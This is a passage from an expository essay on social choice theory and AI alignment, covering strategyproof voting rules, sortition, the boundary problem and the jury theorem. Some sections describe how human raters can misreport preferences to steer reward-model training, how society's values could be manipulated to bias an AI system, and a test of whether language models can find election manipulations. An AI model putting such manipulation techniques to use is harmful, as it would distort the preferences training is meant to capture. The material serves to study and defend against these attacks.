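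A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by reporting false preferences, whatever the others report. Plurality rule isn't strategyproof. In Maskin's example from the 2016 primaries, Rubio's supporters could have stopped Trump by voting for Kasich instead.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

With two options, majority rule is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. In 1961 Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson conjectured that no acceptable rule is strategyproof with three or more options. Allan Gibbard proved the conjecture in 1973, as did Mark Satterthwaite, independently, in 1975.

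The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that accept any ranking from each voter and pick a single winner without using chance. If at least three options can win and the rule is strategyproof, it is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed voter always gets her favorite among the options that can win.

One way to prove this is to turn the rule into a group ranking and apply Arrow's theorem. For simplicity, we assume that no voter ranks two options equally and that every option can win.

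1. Suppose A wins, and one voter then changes her ballot without moving A below any option it was above. A must still win. If D won instead, her old ballot must have ranked A above D, or a voter with those preferences would have gained by submitting the new ballot. But then the new ballot also ranks A above D, so a voter with the new preferences would gain by submitting the old one.
2. If everyone ranks A first, A wins. Some set of ballots makes A win, and by step 1 it keeps winning as voters move it to the top and rearrange the rest.
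3. If everyone has A and B in the top two places, one of them wins. If D won, it would still win after everyone moved A to the top, which contradicts step 2.
4. The group can therefore rank A against B by moving both to the top of every ballot, keeping each voter's order of the two, and seeing which wins. By step 1, the result doesn't depend on how voters order the other options, so Arrow's independence condition holds. Step 2 gives unanimity.
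5. This ranking has no cycles. If everyone moves the same three options to the top, one of the three wins, and it still wins when either of the others drops to third place. It therefore beats both of them.

Arrow's theorem implies that the group ranking has a dictator. Her favorite must also win under the original rule. If another option won, it would still win after everyone moved it and her favorite to the top of their rankings. The group would then rank that option above her favorite, which contradicts her being a dictator.

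The Borda count fails at step 1. When the voter in the example changes her ballot from A, C, B back to A, B, C, A stays at the top of her ballot but stops winning. She can manipulate the result because the Borda count violates independence.

Strategic voting is still possible when ballots ask for scores or grades. Gibbard's version of the theorem covers any procedure that doesn't use chance, whatever its ballots look like. If three or more outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some voter's best ballot will sometimes depend on how the others vote. Under approval voting, for example, a voter may want to approve her second choice only if her favorite can't win.

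The theorem applies only to rules that pick a winner, so a group might ask for a full ranking of the options instead. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, shows that this rarely helps. He assumes that each voter wants the group's ranking to agree with hers on as many pairs of options as possible. With three options, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the voters, is strategyproof with suitable tie-breaking. But no strategyproof rule both treats voters equally and respects unanimous preferences when there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a number of voters divisible by four. A computer search found the proof, and a separate proof-checking program verified the theorem.

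Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by misreporting. The measure is the number of pairs of options on which the group agrees with her after she misreports, divided by the number when she reports honestly. Under the Borda count this ratio has no limit, because the group may agree with an honest voter on no pairs. With five options, the worst case under the Kemeny rule is a ratio between 5 and 10. A rule that orders options by the worst place any voter gives them limits the ratio to 3, but it lets one hostile voter push down an option that everyone else likes.

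### Restricting preferences or using chance

The theorem assumes that people may have any ranking. If their preferences are single-peaked, the group can choose the median favorite, and nobody gains by misreporting. The five members of the testing committee want 0, 1, 3, 6 and 12 months of testing. Amir, who wants none, can report any number, but the other four reports keep the median between 3 and 6. If he reports honestly, he gets 3, the best result available to him. If the committee used the average instead, members could gain by exaggerating. Elif, who wants 12, could raise the average by reporting a higher number.

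A group that has to set two numbers can take the median of each, which remains strategyproof if nobody's preference about one number depends on the other. The economists Kim Border and James Jordan proved that if preferences about one number can depend even slightly on the other, the only strategyproof rules that respect a unanimous favorite are dictatorships.

Another way to remove the incentive to vote strategically is random dictatorship, in which the group draws one ballot at random and adopts that voter's first choice. A voter's ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then she does best by having named her true favorite. In the five-voter example, A wins with probability 60 percent and B with 40 percent.

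Another strategyproof method draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. In this example, A would win with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3. But even an option that everyone ranks first would lose a third of the time, because the draw would leave it out.

Gibbard proved in 1977 that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a mixture of rules that each either depend on a single voter's ballot or choose between two fixed options. If an option that everyone ranks first must always win, only random dictatorship remains. The maximal lottery meets this condition but isn't a random dictatorship, so voters can sometimes manipulate it.

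Random dictatorship is bad at finding compromises. Suppose 100 people each have a different favorite but would all be nearly as happy with the same second choice. Each favorite has a 1 percent chance of winning, and the shared second choice never wins.

### How hard manipulation is, and how often people try it

A group might not need a strategyproof rule if voters can't work out how to manipulate the one it has. Walsh credits this idea to John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick in *Where are the hard manipulation problems?* (2010). According to *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017), finding a successful manipulation is NP-complete for many rules, so no known method solves every case quickly. Under instant runoff, the problem is NP-complete even when only one voter is trying to manipulate the result.

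These results concern the hardest cases, and ordinary cases can be much easier. In Walsh's experiments, instant runoff was usually easy to manipulate. Conitzer and Sandholm show in *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* that one voter can easily find a manipulation when there are few candidates and she knows everyone else's vote. With five candidates, a computer needs to try only 120 rankings.

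Not knowing how others will vote is a better safeguard. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information about the other votes. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily but had more trouble with instant runoff. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have built a test of whether language models can find manipulations when they see all the other ballots, but they have published only baselines, not model results. If models do well, any voter with a chatbot and a good opinion poll could get competent tactical advice.

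Estimates for plurality elections typically put strategic votes at 5 to 20 percent of the total. This probably understates how willing people are to vote strategically, because many voters already favor a leading candidate and have nothing to gain from it. Eggers and Vivyan, in *Who votes more strategically?*, found that in recent British elections older voters were more strategic than younger ones, and richer voters more than poorer ones. A rule that rewards strategic voting may therefore give extra influence to people who already have a lot of it.

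### Raters who misreport

Raters can manipulate AI training in much the same way. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences because training on pooled comparisons works like the Borda count. A rater who wants answer A to beat B can choose C over B, even if she thinks C is worse. Someone rating answers for an hourly wage may not care enough to do this, but a campaigner rating answers about her cause might.

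*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies raters who want to influence the trained model. In a version of its example, Gita values only detail in an answer and Hugo values only warmth. One possible answer has 0.5 units of each, and another has 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. If both raters are honest, the first answer has the higher total value, 1 against 0.75, and Gita gets 0.5. If Gita instead rates answers as though she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail, the first answer appears worthless to her and its total falls to 0.5. Training then favors the second answer, which gives Gita 0.75 and Hugo nothing.

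The same trick works against a method designed to maximize the value to the worst-off rater. One dishonest rater can make another existing method fail almost completely by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody but occurs only in the answer she wants.

Strategyproof training can also lead to worse outcomes. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the highest possible average value. The example of the 100 people shows why. Random dictatorship gives each person their favorite only 1 percent of the time, while the shared second choice would nearly satisfy everyone. By Gibbard's theorem, other strategyproof methods can't do much better.

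To avoid this worst case, they restrict the problem and propose a method that is approximately strategyproof:

1. Estimate from each rater's own choices how much weight that rater gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median weight for each feature.
3. Train the model to do as well as possible under the least favorable medians within the margins of error.

The analysis assumes that the model can turn each feature up or down without affecting the others. If the estimates are exact, the best model then depends only on whether each median is positive or negative. In effect, raters vote on whether they want more or less of each feature, so exaggerating gains them nothing. With noisy estimates, a rater may still gain a little, but the limit on her gain shrinks as she makes more comparisons, halving when the number of comparisons quadruples.

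The assumption about features is hard to meet, since an answer can't easily be both shorter and more detailed. The method also requires many comparisons from each rater. One part of the bound on lost value grows with the number of raters, so a developer with ten times as many raters would need a hundred times as many comparisons from each to keep that part the same.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that with enough raters and comparisons, the method approaches the highest average value. Their proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight, but the two can stay far apart when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60 percent of raters give humor a weight of 1 and the other 40 percent give it −4. The median is 1 but the average is −1, so the method would add humor even though this lowers average value, however many raters there were.

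Developers could also pay people in ways that reward honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can encourage honest answers even when nobody can immediately check whether the answers are true. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Voting query by query

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which exactly strategyproof rules are easy to characterize. The AI system faces many queries, each with two possible answers. People have linear preferences, meaning they value an answer by a weighted sum of its features, as in Ge and colleagues' model. A person's total welfare is the average over all queries.

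Under these assumptions, the group can vote on each query separately, using majority vote or any other rule in which an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to win. A person's vote on one query doesn't affect the others, and it can't hurt the answer she votes for, so she does best by voting honestly every time.

Random dictatorship, one of these rules, draws a person at random for each query and gives the answer that person prefers, so if 80 percent of people prefer an answer, it appears 80 percent of the time. The developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model that varies its answers can give everyone the same expected welfare, or come as close to it as the developer likes.

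None of this contradicts the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that people may rank the possible outcomes in any order. Ten queries with two answers each have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, and linear preferences exclude most rankings of them. For example, they exclude the preferences of someone who wants an assistant to treat two political parties alike, by criticizing both or neither. Her best vote on one party depends on the result for the other, so majority voting on each query wouldn't be strategyproof if such preferences were allowed. Gibbard's 1977 theorem also assumes a wider range of preferences, which is why random dictatorship isn't the only strategyproof rule here.

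The limit to two answers also matters, because the theorem would apply to each query if the system chose among three or more answers, as language models do, and people could rank them in any order.

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare random dictatorship would lose in four sets of real choices. They measured welfare as the gain over picking answers by coin toss and compared it with the highest possible total.

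| Choices | Share of possible gain lost | Average majority margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Which patient should get a kidney | 15.7% | 66 |
| Which AI answer is better | 26.0% | 60 |
| Where a charity should send food | 31.0% | 52 |
| Whom to save in trolley problems | 41.8% | 41 |

Giving each answer as often as people prefer it loses more where people disagree more. If 80 percent of people prefer an answer and all care equally, giving it 80 percent of the time achieves only 60 percent of the possible gain over a coin toss. The loss for AI answers is smaller than this example suggests, because the queries on which people agree most account for much of the possible gain. A majority vote on each query would avoid this loss when everyone cares equally, but it would give the minority no influence on that query.

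The AI comparisons came from 2,387 people, while the food choices came from 19 people involved with one charity. In theory, random dictatorship can lose almost all of the possible gain when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. That pattern didn't arise in these four cases. But some people rating AI answers ended up worse off than they would have with a coin toss, and this also happened under the rule that maximized total welfare.

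The researchers tested the linear assumption by allowing the value of a feature to rise or fall unevenly. This clearly improved predictions only for kidneys, where using the linear model reduced welfare by about 1 percent. The test covered features of a single choice, so it didn't check whether people care about combinations of answers, as the person who wants the parties treated alike does.

The study also shows how raters can manipulate ordinary training by exaggerating. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who values one answer 0.5 units more than another picks it 62 percent of the time. If she always picks it, she appears to care much more and has more influence on the model. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, nobody can exaggerate further, and training can become equivalent to random dictatorship. But the choices no longer show how strongly people feel.

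This result assumes that the model gives each answer roughly as often as raters choose it. If developers instead optimize the model strongly for high scores, raters can benefit from misreporting their view of a third answer, as in the Borda count.

### Influence on the values people report

Strategyproof rules protect against false reports, but they take people's real preferences as given. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that someone could steer an AI system by influencing the values of the society it learns from. They could also influence whose values count or how designers measure them. The system would then serve that person even if everyone reported honestly.

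Not all such influence is bad, since education and moral argument change people's values too. Baum argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell acceptable influence from unacceptable. They can't get that standard by adding up society's values, because the influence they are trying to judge may already have shaped those values.

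## Who takes part

Even when everyone votes honestly, the result depends on who has standing, meaning whose preferences and values count. Suppose an AI image tool has 1 million users, and 80 percent of them want to be able to edit photos of strangers. Another 9 million people could appear in those photos, and 70 percent of them object. If only the users vote, the feature wins by four to one. If all 10 million people vote, it gets 3.5 million votes and loses.

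### The boundary problem

A vote can't settle who has standing, because it can't start without a list of voters. If people support whichever electorate gives them the result they want, a vote among the users would keep everyone else out and a vote among all 10 million would let everyone in, so each group would confirm itself as the electorate.

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a decision the boundary problem. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) notes that the classic works on democracy paid it little attention. *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (Tännsjö) quotes Frederick Whelan's argument that the problem has no democratic solution, because democracy is a method for groups that already exist.

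Theorists have therefore looked for a principle that could decide who votes without holding a vote. One such principle gives a say to everyone the decision affects, which would include the 9 million. But who is affected depends on what the group decides. If it rejects the feature, no stranger appears in an edited photo. So the principle has to cover everyone any of the options might affect, and for a powerful AI system that could be everyone alive.

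Another principle gives a say to everyone the decision coerces or commands. A country's AI law governs developers and users within its borders. The image tool's rules bind only its users, so this principle would leave out the strangers in the photos, who have the most to lose. Both principles also seem to give votes to tourists and children, whom few countries allow to vote.

Citizenship is easier to apply because governments already keep lists of voters, and nobody can easily change those lists to win a single vote about AI. But a model that anyone can download will also affect people in other countries, who would have no vote. A company can easily reach its users, and they know the product well, but the company partly controls who they are through its prices and the countries it serves.

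Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, argues that no general principle can determine who should vote. A rejected suitor may care deeply about whom someone marries, but has no right to a vote on it. A university can let a whole department, a small committee, or a committee with outside experts choose a new colleague, and each may be reasonable depending on the department. In her view, the right electorate depends on what a practice is for and on local circumstances. She thinks the principle about affected people is often better as a guide to how decision-makers should reason. They should consider affected people's interests even when those people don't vote.

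This is persuasive for universities, whose purposes are fairly clear. It is less helpful for a general-purpose AI assistant, because people disagree about what the assistant is for. But it does suggest using different electorates for different questions. Users could decide how formal the image tool's messages are, while a wider public decides what the tool may do with photos of strangers.

### Children, future people, animals and AI systems

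Elections usually exclude children because they may lack the judgment to vote well. Baum points out that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15. He thinks excluding them may do little harm if their parents are included, since parents care a great deal about their children's future. But parents and children can disagree. Young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people, for example, which could matter for a chatbot that talks to the public.

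Future people are in a weaker position, because living people tend to give less weight to distant events. Some decisions also affect who will exist. Baum's example is technologically enhanced "posthumans". Most Americans in one poll opposed several kinds of enhancement, so an extremely powerful AI system that counted only the views of present humans might prevent posthumans from existing.

The danger for animals is that machines will copy the values of the people who profit from animals. Farms already use some robots to manage livestock. A robot that learned its values only from a farm's managers might treat the animals worse than a farmhand with some sympathy for them would. If the robot also gave the animals standing, it might find ways to treat them better at little cost. It might also conclude that it should set them free.

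AI systems might one day have a claim to standing. Baum cites a proposal by F. Patrick Hubbard that would grant legal standing to systems with complex social skills, self-consciousness and the ability to pursue a group's benefit. But software is easy to copy. If every copy had a vote, anyone able to pay to run more copies than there are people could outvote humanity. The developer could also train the copies to hold any views it chose.

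Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to deny AI systems a vote merely because they would win, and compares this to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. The comparison is weaker when one company can quickly create the majority by copying a model. A group could give one vote to each model instead of each copy, but developers could then make many slightly different models. If all AI systems together had a fixed share of the votes, copying would not increase it, but somebody would have to set the share. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by never building AI systems that deserve standing.

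### Voting for someone else

Animals and future people can't vote, so they would need proxies to vote on their behalf, as a colleague might for a member who can't attend a meeting. In liquid democracy, voters can pass their votes to someone better informed, who can pass them on in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers have studied two problems with this system: a few people may collect very many votes, and delegations can run in a circle, so that nobody casts the votes.

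A cow or an unborn person cannot dismiss a proxy who votes badly, as a voter can, or correct an AI agent that speaks for them, as a living participant could. Their proxies have to guess what they would want and may substitute their own views. If each future person counted equally, their proxies could outvote everyone alive, and the choice of proxies would largely determine the outcome. A more cautious arrangement would let proxies raise objections or delay a decision but not vote.

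### The chance that one vote decides

Many people who have standing don't use it. Voting takes time, and a single vote rarely changes the result, though estimates of how rarely have varied enormously. *Casting the Decisive Vote* (Ord, 2023) gives a simple lower bound on the chance that one vote decides a majority vote between two options. Let *n* be the number of other voters, assumed even for simplicity, and let *p* be the underdog's chance of winning.

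1. One more vote decides the result if the others tie.
2. Ord assumes that the probabilities of the possible vote shares have a single peak. On at least one side of a tie, the probabilities therefore never fall as the share gets closer to 50 percent.
3. That side covers about *n*/2 possible results, and together they have a probability of at least about *p*. A tie is at least as likely as the average result on that side, so its probability is at least about 2*p*/*n*.

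If an election has a million voters and the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning, one vote has at least a 1 in 5 million chance of deciding the result. If the better option would be worth $100 to each of a million people, that vote is worth at least $20 to them in total, but only $0.00002 to a voter who counts just her own $100. So voting can make sense for people who care about others, but it makes much less sense for people who want only their own gain.

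Some older estimates of the chance of a tie assumed that every voter independently picks an option with the same known probability. If that probability is exactly 50 percent, the chance of a tie among *n* voters is roughly 1 in √*n*. If it is 50.5 percent, the chance in an electorate the size of America's in 2004 is about 1 in 10^2,659. The model produces these extremes because it treats the expected vote share as known almost exactly. Real elections contradict the second figure. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had about 2.5 million voters, depended on a single vote.

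In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) used polls and forecasts to estimate the chance that one vote would decide the 2008 US presidential election. It was 1 in 60 million for an average voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in four closely contested states. The chance is far smaller where the result is certain. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) writes that in California, for example, the chance of a tie in the presidential vote is much less than 1 in 20 million. That is consistent with Ord's bound, because the underdog there has almost no chance of winning.

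The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Rationality of Voting* explains that some people vote for reasons other than changing the result, such as expressing loyalty to a group or an idea, or enjoying politics. A public vote on AI could therefore attract people with strong opinions about technology and miss many people whom the decision affects more.

### When staying home helps

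Under some voting rules, people can do better by not voting at all. Suppose 21 people use instant runoff to choose among three options:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 7 | A, B, C |
| 6 | B, C, A |
| 8 | C, A, B |

B has the fewest first places, so the rule eliminates it. Its six supporters move to C, which beats A by 14 to 7. If two of A's supporters stay home, A has only five first places and is eliminated instead. Its remaining supporters move to B, which beats C by 11 to 8. In this example of the no-show paradox, the two absent voters gain by not voting, because they prefer B to C.

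The Borda count doesn't have this problem. An extra ballot gives more points to the options its voter ranks higher, so it can't change the winner to an option she likes less. The same is true of plurality rule. But in 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four options and 25 voters, a voter can sometimes get a result she prefers by staying home under any rule that elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

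For example, one such rule picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. Suppose six people vote:

| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D, C |
| 2 | B, D, C, A |
| 1 | D, C, A, B |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |

B's worst defeat is 4 to 2 against A, and C's is 4 to 2 against D. A and D each lose a contest 5 to 1, so B and C tie for first. If the tie-breaker picks B, a seventh voter with the ranking A, B, C, D would make C win, because her ballot increases A's lead over B to three votes but reduces D's lead over C to one. She prefers B to C, so she gets a better result by not voting. If the tie-breaker picks C, a voter with the ranking D, C, B, A has the same problem, because her ballot makes B win.

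In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016) lowered Moulin's threshold from 25 voters to 12. They used a program that checks whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true, then turned its output into a proof that people can read. Twelve is the lowest possible number, because the program also found a rule for four options that avoids the paradox with up to 11 voters. A committee that small, choosing among four options, can therefore always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, without giving anyone a reason to stay away.

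Moulin's theorem gives supporters of the Borda count an argument against Condorcet's test, but the argument has limited practical force. If there is a Condorcet winner both with and without a voter's ballot, voting can't give her a worse result than abstaining. A majority already prefers the winner without her ballot to any option she likes less, and her ballot only adds to that majority. The no-show paradox therefore requires a set of ballots with no Condorcet winner, which is rare in public elections. A voter would also need to know a great deal about the other ballots to exploit it.

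### Samples and volunteers

A group too large to consult in full can consult a random sample of its members. If opinion is evenly split, the share in favor among 1,000 randomly chosen people will be within about 3 percentage points of the true share 95 percent of the time. With 40 people, the margin is about 15 points. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

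Small samples can also miss groups. If a group makes up 10 percent of the population, a random panel of 40 has an 8 percent chance of including at most one of its members. Choosing representatives at random is usually called *sortition*, and *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) examines how far a uniform draw gives groups their fair share of seats. A uniform draw does this on average, but an assembly is usually drawn only once, so a group can still get less than its share.

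A larger problem is that most people who are invited decline. The organizers of Climate Assembly UK, a citizens' assembly in 2020, wrote to 30,000 households. According to *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020), the letters reached about 60,000 people, of whom 1,715 volunteered. Sending more letters reduces sampling error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the people who accept differ from those who refuse.

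Suppose organizers invite 10,000 people, of whom 30 percent have degrees. If 6 percent of the graduates accept and 2 percent of the others do, the pool will contain 180 graduates and 140 others. A random panel would be more than half graduates. To get a panel of 40 that matches the population, the organizers need 12 graduates and 28 others. A graduate in the pool then has a 6.7 percent chance of selection, and anyone else has a 20 percent chance.

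This gives both groups the same chance among the people invited, with 0.4 percent of each ending up on the panel, though it looks unfair to graduates who volunteer. So organizers have to choose between equal chances among volunteers and equal chances among the whole population. Neither option gives a real chance to someone who would never accept an invitation.

### Algorithms that select citizens' assemblies

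Real assemblies set quotas for several features at once, such as age, gender, education and region, so even finding a panel that meets them all is hard. Older algorithms picked people one at a time and tried to avoid breaking a quota later. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used algorithm of this kind on data from ten assemblies. In nine of them, some volunteers had almost no chance of selection because of their combination of features.

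The Leximin algorithm makes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected as high as the quotas allow, then does the same for the second lowest, and so on. In one case, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 places, so the average chance was 6.4 percent. Under an older algorithm, at least one volunteer had a chance of 0.03 percent or less, while under Leximin everyone had at least 2.6 percent.

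Leximin is easy to manipulate, however. In the example of the 320 volunteers, a graduate who claimed to have no degree would nearly triple her chance of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) explains that, when there are more features, a volunteer can sometimes guarantee herself a place by claiming a rare combination needed to fill the quotas. Minimizing the highest chance limits such gains, but it can leave other volunteers with no chance. The paper's algorithm, Goldilocks, limits both very high and very low chances by minimizing the sum of two ratios, the highest chance to the average and the average to the lowest. On real data, it came close to the best possible values for both the highest and lowest chances in most cases.

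Organizers can also let the public check the lottery. They publish a list of, say, 1,000 possible panels with the names removed and draw one live. Volunteers can work out their chances of being selected by counting the panels that include them.

Selection methods that give every volunteer the same chance can still produce different combinations of people. Suppose a panel needs one woman and one man, and the volunteers are a woman and a man from the city and a woman and a man from the countryside. Tossing a coin between the city pair and the country pair gives everyone a 50 percent chance, but the panel never includes people from both places. Drawing the woman and the man separately also gives everyone a 50 percent chance, and it allows mixed panels.

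de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, avoid such patterns by making every panel that meets the quotas equally likely. In principle, an organizer could do this by drawing names at random, discarding any panel that breaks a quota and starting again. That would take far too long, so their algorithm uses shortcuts, and it worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. Its panels tended to include more varied combinations of features than Leximin's, and were more likely to meet quotas that the organizers had left out. The cost is that volunteers' chances are less equal. A second version of the algorithm lets organizers set those chances in advance.

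Some members also leave after selection. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) therefore proposes choosing panels that are likely to stay representative when people drop out.

None of these methods can balance a panel on a feature that nobody records. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* cites an Irish analysis which found that people who support and join citizens' assemblies tend to be more politically engaged or more dissatisfied with government policy. Most assemblies don't measure members' opinions at the start, so a panel can match the population on age and education and still hold unusual views. Before it begins, an assembly on AI should at least ask its members and a random sample of the public the same opinion questions.

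### How much a sample can tell an AI developer

AI training also relies on samples, but it has to settle a huge number of questions at once. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models this by treating each piece of data as one randomly chosen person's view on one randomly chosen question. The developer then chooses from a limited set of policies, each of which answers every question.

If every question has two possible answers, the developer can pick the policy that agrees with the largest number of sampled views. Qiu proves that with enough data, this policy will almost certainly agree with the population nearly as often as the best available policy does. Halving the permitted error requires roughly four times as much data.

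The amount of data needed also grows with the flexibility of the policies. Qiu measures this flexibility by the VC dimension, which here is the largest number of questions that the policies can answer in every possible combination. If the only policies are "always cautious" and "always permissive", the VC dimension is 1. If a policy can answer each of 100 questions independently, the VC dimension is 100, and Qiu's bound on the necessary data is more than 100 times as large. With too little data, a flexible policy can fit the quirks of the sample instead of the views of the population.

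A version of Arrow's theorem applies when a question has three or more answers and the group's members may hold any combination of rankings. No method based on samples can then meet versions of Arrow's unanimity and independence conditions and also settle on an order for every pair of answers that doesn't divide the population evenly. Collecting more data doesn't remove this conflict.

Links between questions can sometimes remove the conflict by limiting which combinations of answers are possible. For example, a jury may refuse to punish a small theft more harshly than a large one. But Qiu proves that under somewhat stronger versions of the conditions, the impossibility returns if these limits leave a certain kind of cycle. Such a cycle exists when, for some question, the group can always swap two answers to put A above B, B above C, or C above A, and the policy will still be available.

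### Who rates AI answers

Qiu's positive results assume that the data come from randomly chosen members of the population, but developers usually get comparisons from paid raters or from users who choose to give feedback. In 2022, OpenAI reported hiring about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and OpenAI chose them partly through a screening test. They agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

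Those 40 people could produce tens of thousands of comparisons, but from extra comparisons by the same raters, the developer would learn those raters' preferences more precisely and little about anyone else's. InstructGPT is also several years old, so its raters are weak evidence about who trains current models.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues recruited much more widely for the PRISM dataset, published in 2024. They had 1,500 people from 75 countries rate AI answers and recorded each person's background. Developers can use these records to see whether groups disagree, though the dataset averages only 20 people per country.

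Feedback from users has a different bias. If training counts every comparison equally, the most active users have the most influence, as they did with Tay. A developer can fix this by giving each person the same total weight. It can also give more weight to groups with too few raters, which serves a similar purpose to quotas in an assembly. Both corrections require a record of who made each comparison, which developers often don't keep, and neither can supply the views of a group with no raters.

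### Why minorities may need more than a fair sample

A perfectly representative panel can still ignore a minority, depending on its voting rule. Suppose a panel of 100 people has to choose ten principles for an AI system from a list of 20. Sixty of them approve one set of ten, and the other 40 approve the remaining ten. If the ten principles with the most approvals win, the 60 get all ten of theirs and the 40 get none.

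Proportional representation requires the result itself to reflect the size of each group. Proportional approval voting, which the Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed in the 1890s, is one rule that does this here. It scores each possible set of principles. Each voter adds 1 point for the first principle in the set that she approves, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on, and the set with the most points wins. The larger group's sixth principle adds 60/6 = 10 points, and the smaller group's fourth adds 40/4 = 10. A seventh for the larger group would add 8.6, and a fifth for the smaller group would add 8. So the larger group gets six principles and the smaller group gets four.

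But this rule can't correct an unrepresentative sample. If recruitment had produced 80 people from the larger group and 20 from the smaller one, the same rule would have given the larger group eight principles and the smaller group two. Results that are proportional for the whole population therefore require both a representative sample and a proportional rule.

Proportionality works best when there are several places to fill, or when an AI system can vary its answers. A regulator that must either license a system or refuse it can't give a minority 40 percent of the decision. With written principles, the majority's six and the minority's four may contradict each other.

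## When a majority is likely to be right

When a regulator decides whether to license an AI system, the dispute may be about whether the system will cause a certain kind of accident. One side is then right, and the vote is evidence about which. In 1785 Condorcet worked out when that evidence is good in his jury theorem, which is the main mathematical argument that large groups judge better than small ones.

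### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, *n*, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer. Each is right with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, and votes for the answer she believes. The probability that the majority is right is

*P*(*n*) = Σ [*n*! / (*k*!(*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the sum covers every *k* greater than *n*/2. Each term is the probability that exactly *k* people are right. According to the theorem, if *p* is above 1/2, *P*(*n*) rises as the group grows and approaches 1. If *p* is below 1/2, it falls toward 0.

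| Number of voters | Majority is right if *p* = 0.6 | Majority is right if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

To see why size helps, suppose two people join a group of three, and each of the five is right with probability *p* = 0.6. The newcomers can change the result only if the original three split two to one. The chance that the majority of three is wrong by one vote and both newcomers are right is 0.288 × 0.36, or 10.4 percent. The chance that it is right by one vote and both newcomers are wrong is 0.432 × 0.16, or 6.9 percent. The newcomers correct more mistakes than they cause, and the same is true at every group size if *p* is above 1/2.

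The limit follows from the law of large numbers, which implies that the share of right votes in a large group is almost certainly close to *p*. That share has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For the majority to be wrong, it has to fall short of *p* by at least *p* − 1/2. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its average, the probability of this is at most

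*p*(1 − *p*) / [*n*(*p* − 1/2)²].

With *p* = 0.6, the bound is 24/*n*. This is crude, since it allows a 24 percent chance of error with 101 voters when the real chance is 2 percent. But the bound shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the majority's chance of being right approaches 1.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that a similar result holds for plurality rule with more than two options, where voters don't need to be right more than half the time. If 40 percent tend to pick the correct option and 30 percent tend to pick each of two wrong ones, a large enough electorate will almost certainly choose correctly.

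### What makes an answer correct

The theorem applies only if one answer is correct regardless of how people vote. This condition clearly holds when a group forecasts accidents, but less clearly when it votes on how an assistant should behave.

Baum points out that the argument from wise crowds needs an outside standard of "better." In AI ethics, the designers have to choose that standard before they consult anyone, but people often want an AI system to follow society's values precisely so that its designers won't impose their own.

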